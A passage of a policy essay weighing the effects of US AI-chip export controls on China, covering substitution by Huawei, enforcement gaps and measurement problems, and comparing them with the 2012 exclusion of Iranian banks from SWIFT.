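Critics argue that the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips that they would otherwise have ignored. The second Clayton model predicts this kind of response, and Huawei's growing role in the legal market fits it. Akimitsu also gives a reason to expect substitution in the long run. Reserves of critical minerals are less concentrated than refining, so the concentration in refining comes from investment, and other countries could build their own capacity. The same is true of chipmaking, though building capacity can be slow, as ASML's decades of work on EUV machines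 show.

However, China was trying to replace foreign chips long before October 2022. Its government announced the "Made in China 2025" industrial plan in 2015, and Huawei launched its first Ascend chip for data centres in 2019. The controls can account for only the growth in Chinese chipmaking since October 2022 that would not have happened anyway, and nobody has a good measure of it.

Both accounts could be right over different periods. China might have less compute for several years and then have an industry that the United States can't pressure. Whether that is a good trade depends on how long the shortage lasts and how much the missing years of AI development matter. People who expect AI to become decisive soon put more weight on the shortage, while those who expect a long competition worry more about Huawei.

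A third group thinks that poor enforcement makes the record almost useless for settling this. They can cite Grunewald's estimate that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI compute. As in a drug trial where many of the patients never took the drug, a weak result would show little about what full enforcement could do. But a government choosing a policy should count difficulty of enforcement as part of the result. If a control would work only with inspectors in every Malaysian data centre, the government should judge it partly on the chance of getting those inspectors.

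### No second China to compare with

Full compliance is a poor standard for judging the controls in any of these accounts. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) cites the political scientist David Baldwin's argument that economic pressure almost never achieves it and that analysts should instead compare the outcome with what would have happened otherwise. For chip controls, that means estimating how much compute China would have had without them.

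The usual method, comparing China with a similar country that faced no controls, is hard to apply because no other country outside the United States has an AI industry of China's size, and the controls also affect the countries that might serve as a comparison. Suppose Nvidia can make 100 chips and would sell 15 to China and 85 elsewhere. A control cuts China's purchases to 5, and Nvidia sells the other 10 to its remaining customers. The gap between China and everyone else grows from 70 to 90. Assuming that the control had no effect on other countries would put China's loss at 20 chips instead of the actual 10.

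Comparing China before and after a rule is also difficult because the rules have changed often. Tom's Hardware reports that the Commerce Department sent a replacement for the Diffusion Rule for review in February 2026 and then withdrew it. Buyers who expect a stricter rule may stockpile chips, which raises sales just before a control and lowers them just after it.

American policy also affects Huawei's sales directly. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes US guidance warning that people who use or buy certain advanced Chinese chips could face criminal penalties. If few companies outside China buy Huawei accelerators, the reason could be their quality, limited supply or this warning. The rise in GPU rental prices in 2026 would also have led some customers to cancel projects anyway.

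Researchers could test the effect of the November rule, which applies to rentals above about 760 H100s, by looking for contracts just below that size. A sudden cluster of 700-chip rentals after November 2026, with few at 800, would be hard to explain by general demand. It would show that companies were responding to the threshold, but also that they had found a way round it. Grey-market prices could help as well. If smuggled chips became much more expensive in China than the same chips elsewhere, that would suggest tighter supply, though a jump in Chinese demand could have the same effect.

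### Iran's banks and SWIFT

The exclusion of Iranian banks from SWIFT is an earlier case of a control applied through one central organisation. In March 2012 the European Union prohibited SWIFT from serving Iranian banks that were under EU sanctions. SWIFT disconnected about thirty of them within days. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to 1.5 million in 2012, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in 2015, and SWIFT reconnected most of the banks early in 2016.

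The SWIFT ban was only one of several measures in place during this apparent success. The EU's ban on Iranian oil took full effect in July 2012, and the United States was threatening foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank. In their first paper, Clayton and colleagues mention US demands that European banks stop financing Iran's trade with third countries, and explain that banks obey such demands because their American business is worth more to them. Nobody can separate the effect of losing SWIFT from that of those threats.

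The exclusion was hard to get around through official channels. After the United States left the nuclear agreement in 2018, SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks again, against the EU's wishes. France, Germany and the United Kingdom set up an alternative called INSTEX, which completed one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023. The second Clayton paper helps explain why. A payment system is useful only if other banks have joined it, and countries aligned with the United States often supply more than 80% or 90% of the financial services a country buys abroad.

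Accelerators have less of this protection, because a Huawei chip calculates just as fast when few foreigners own one. Programmers prefer to write software for popular chips, which gives Nvidia some of SWIFT's advantage, but China has enough developers to support a second software system at home. Iran had no comparable way to build its own version of the world's payment network.

*Hosting is not capturing* (2026) lists dollar clearing and semiconductor supply chains as similar channels of power. But SWIFT was close to a true chokepoint for Iran's banks in 2012, whereas Chinese developers in 2026 had Huawei chips, smuggled chips and any computing power they could still rent. EUV machines are a closer match to SWIFT, since only ASML sells them.

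The aims also differ. Iran could get its banks reconnected by making a deal, so the sanctions gave it a reason to negotiate. China has no such deal available under the chip controls, and a government that expects to be cut off indefinitely has more reason to invest in alternatives.

Even Iran eventually found ways around the pressure. By 2024 it was again exporting well over a million barrels of oil a day, nearly all of it to China, through traders and small banks with little American business to lose. A cloud company that needs only one order of chips has similarly little to lose.
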